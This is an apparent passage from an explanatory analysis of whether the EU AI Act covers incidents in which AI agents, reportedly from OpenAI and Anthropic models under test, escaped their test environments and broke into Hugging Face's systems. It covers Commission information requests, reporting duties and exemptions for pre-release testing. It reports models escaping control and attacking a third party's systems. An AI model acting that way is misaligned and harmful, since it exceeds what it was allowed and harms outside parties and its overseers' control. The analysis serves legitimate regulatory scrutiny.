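The AI Office stands to learn the most from the first question. Because it asks for every instance, it can learn of incidents it didn't know about, which should include those a company left unreported because it judged them minor. The company also has to do the searching, since it has the transcripts. A misleading answer can lead to a fine, so a company that leaves out an incident takes a risk that it doesn't take when it decides an incident isn't serious enough to report.

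The panel's involvement was less formal than a qualified alert. No such alert is publicly known, and the AI Office didn't need one to send the requests. The European Commission's list of panel members includes Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, and Herbosch, who wrote about whether the attack was reportable. The panel could therefore draw on unusually detailed knowledge of the case. The Commission hasn't said which members helped write the questions.

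The panel met again on 23 November, for the first time in person. The AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions, and they discussed the panel's priorities in areas including evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. The European Commission describes this as deciding the scope of the work, so if the panel reaches its own conclusions on the incidents, it probably won't do so soon.

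### Will the Commission open proceedings?

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. In an account dated 6 December, Stanciuc quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

The two statements are compatible, since officials can prepare a case while they read the replies. But Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the Commission could still decide that the replies are good enough. Opening proceedings would allow the Commission to work towards a fine, but would not mean that it had found a breach.

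Bloomberg's sources also said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then have to show that the companies should have foreseen that their models might escape and attack someone, and that they did too little about it. The definition of a serious incident would hardly matter, unlike in a case about late or missing incident reports.

The companies already had these duties in July, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August. If it fined OpenAI only for what happened in July, OpenAI could argue that the power to fine didn't yet apply. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor risk assessments continued after 2 August, which may be one reason it asked what the companies had changed.

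### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The companies can cite the exemptions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) for research, testing and development before a model's release. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

Küsters, of the German think tank Centre for European Policy, concludes from Article 2(8) that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. He also reads the duty to report in Article 55 as applying only to models on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers likewise think the Act does not cover the testing.

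The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, such as the companies' testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it plans to decide this case by case. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Bastians and Herbosch also favour a broad reading but are less sure that the courts would accept it.

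Much depends on which model a case is about:

| Model | On the market at the time of the incident? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's unreleased model | No, and OpenAI says it never intended to release it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Released on 9 July, while the incident was under way |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unclear, because Anthropic gives no exact date for the incident |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Unclear, for the same reason |
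| Anthropic's internal research model | Apparently not |

The exemptions are hardest to get around for the model mainly responsible for the attack, which OpenAI had tested internally but not released. Article 2(8) describes this situation. Article 2(6) is less useful to OpenAI, because a company that uses a model to improve its commercial products would struggle to show that scientific research was the model's sole purpose.

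GPT-5.6 Sol is a better basis for a case. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI released it before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. If that release included the EU, Sol was already on the market during the break-in, and Article 2(8) exempts only testing done before a model is placed on the market. OpenAI could reply that the test began before the release, or that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards than the one it released. The second reply is weak, because the Commission treats different versions of a model as the same model, and the Code calls for providers to test versions with few safeguards. Bastians and Herbosch add that once Sol's involvement made the incident reportable, the report had to cover the unreleased model too, since a report without the main attacker would make little sense.

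The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would have little purpose if nothing before release counted, but it doesn't cancel the exemptions. One way to reconcile them is that the duty begins when the model goes on the market, and the provider must by then have dealt with the risks from its development. On that reading, OpenAI could be liable for how it tested Sol but not for a model it never releases.

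According to Bastians and Herbosch, some lawyers go further and think that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even though the rules can be enforced only after its release. The Commission could also argue, based on its view of a model's lifecycle, that OpenAI's unreleased model was already on the market if it was a further-trained version of one already on sale. It isn't clear from OpenAI's statements whether it was.

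The claim that internal testing can itself count as placing a model on the market is harder to defend, because a company that runs a test on its own computers isn't supplying the model to anyone. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it affects the rights of people in the EU. It could therefore matter whether the agents broke into European systems or took Europeans' data, and the October requests included questions about whether the EU was affected. But the guidelines can't widen the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to take the question to court.

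The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached the internet, but their test doesn't fit the Act's definition of real-world testing well. That definition refers to AI systems, not models, and to a planned trial outside the laboratory that gathers data on how a system performs its intended purpose, whereas nobody planned these attacks. Uuk's argument works better in a simpler form, which is that breaking into a stranger's database isn't testing at all, so an exemption for testing doesn't cover it. A court might accept that, but it would still have to find a duty that applied to the model.

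Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption, and thinks the Act would need an update if the exemption is as broad as the companies might hope. He believes the risk begins as soon as the technology exists, even before a company puts it on sale.

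Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, considers the Act insufficient for frontier models. He argues partly that the AI Office can't restrict a model's availability in the EU. That is legally wrong, since Article 93 lets the Commission do so. But using that power wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because taking a model off the market doesn't stop its developer from testing it.

The Commission could reduce the uncertainty about reporting without changing the law. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that it amend its guidelines to say that attacks by a model count as serious incidents. They also suggest promising more lenient treatment to companies that report everything, much as aviation rules protect people who report safety problems. Leniency would encourage reports about unreleased models, for which the legal duty to report is weakest. But a company could come to treat reporting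 as a substitute for building a secure test environment, so the Commission would have to make clear that leniency ends if the same failure keeps happening.
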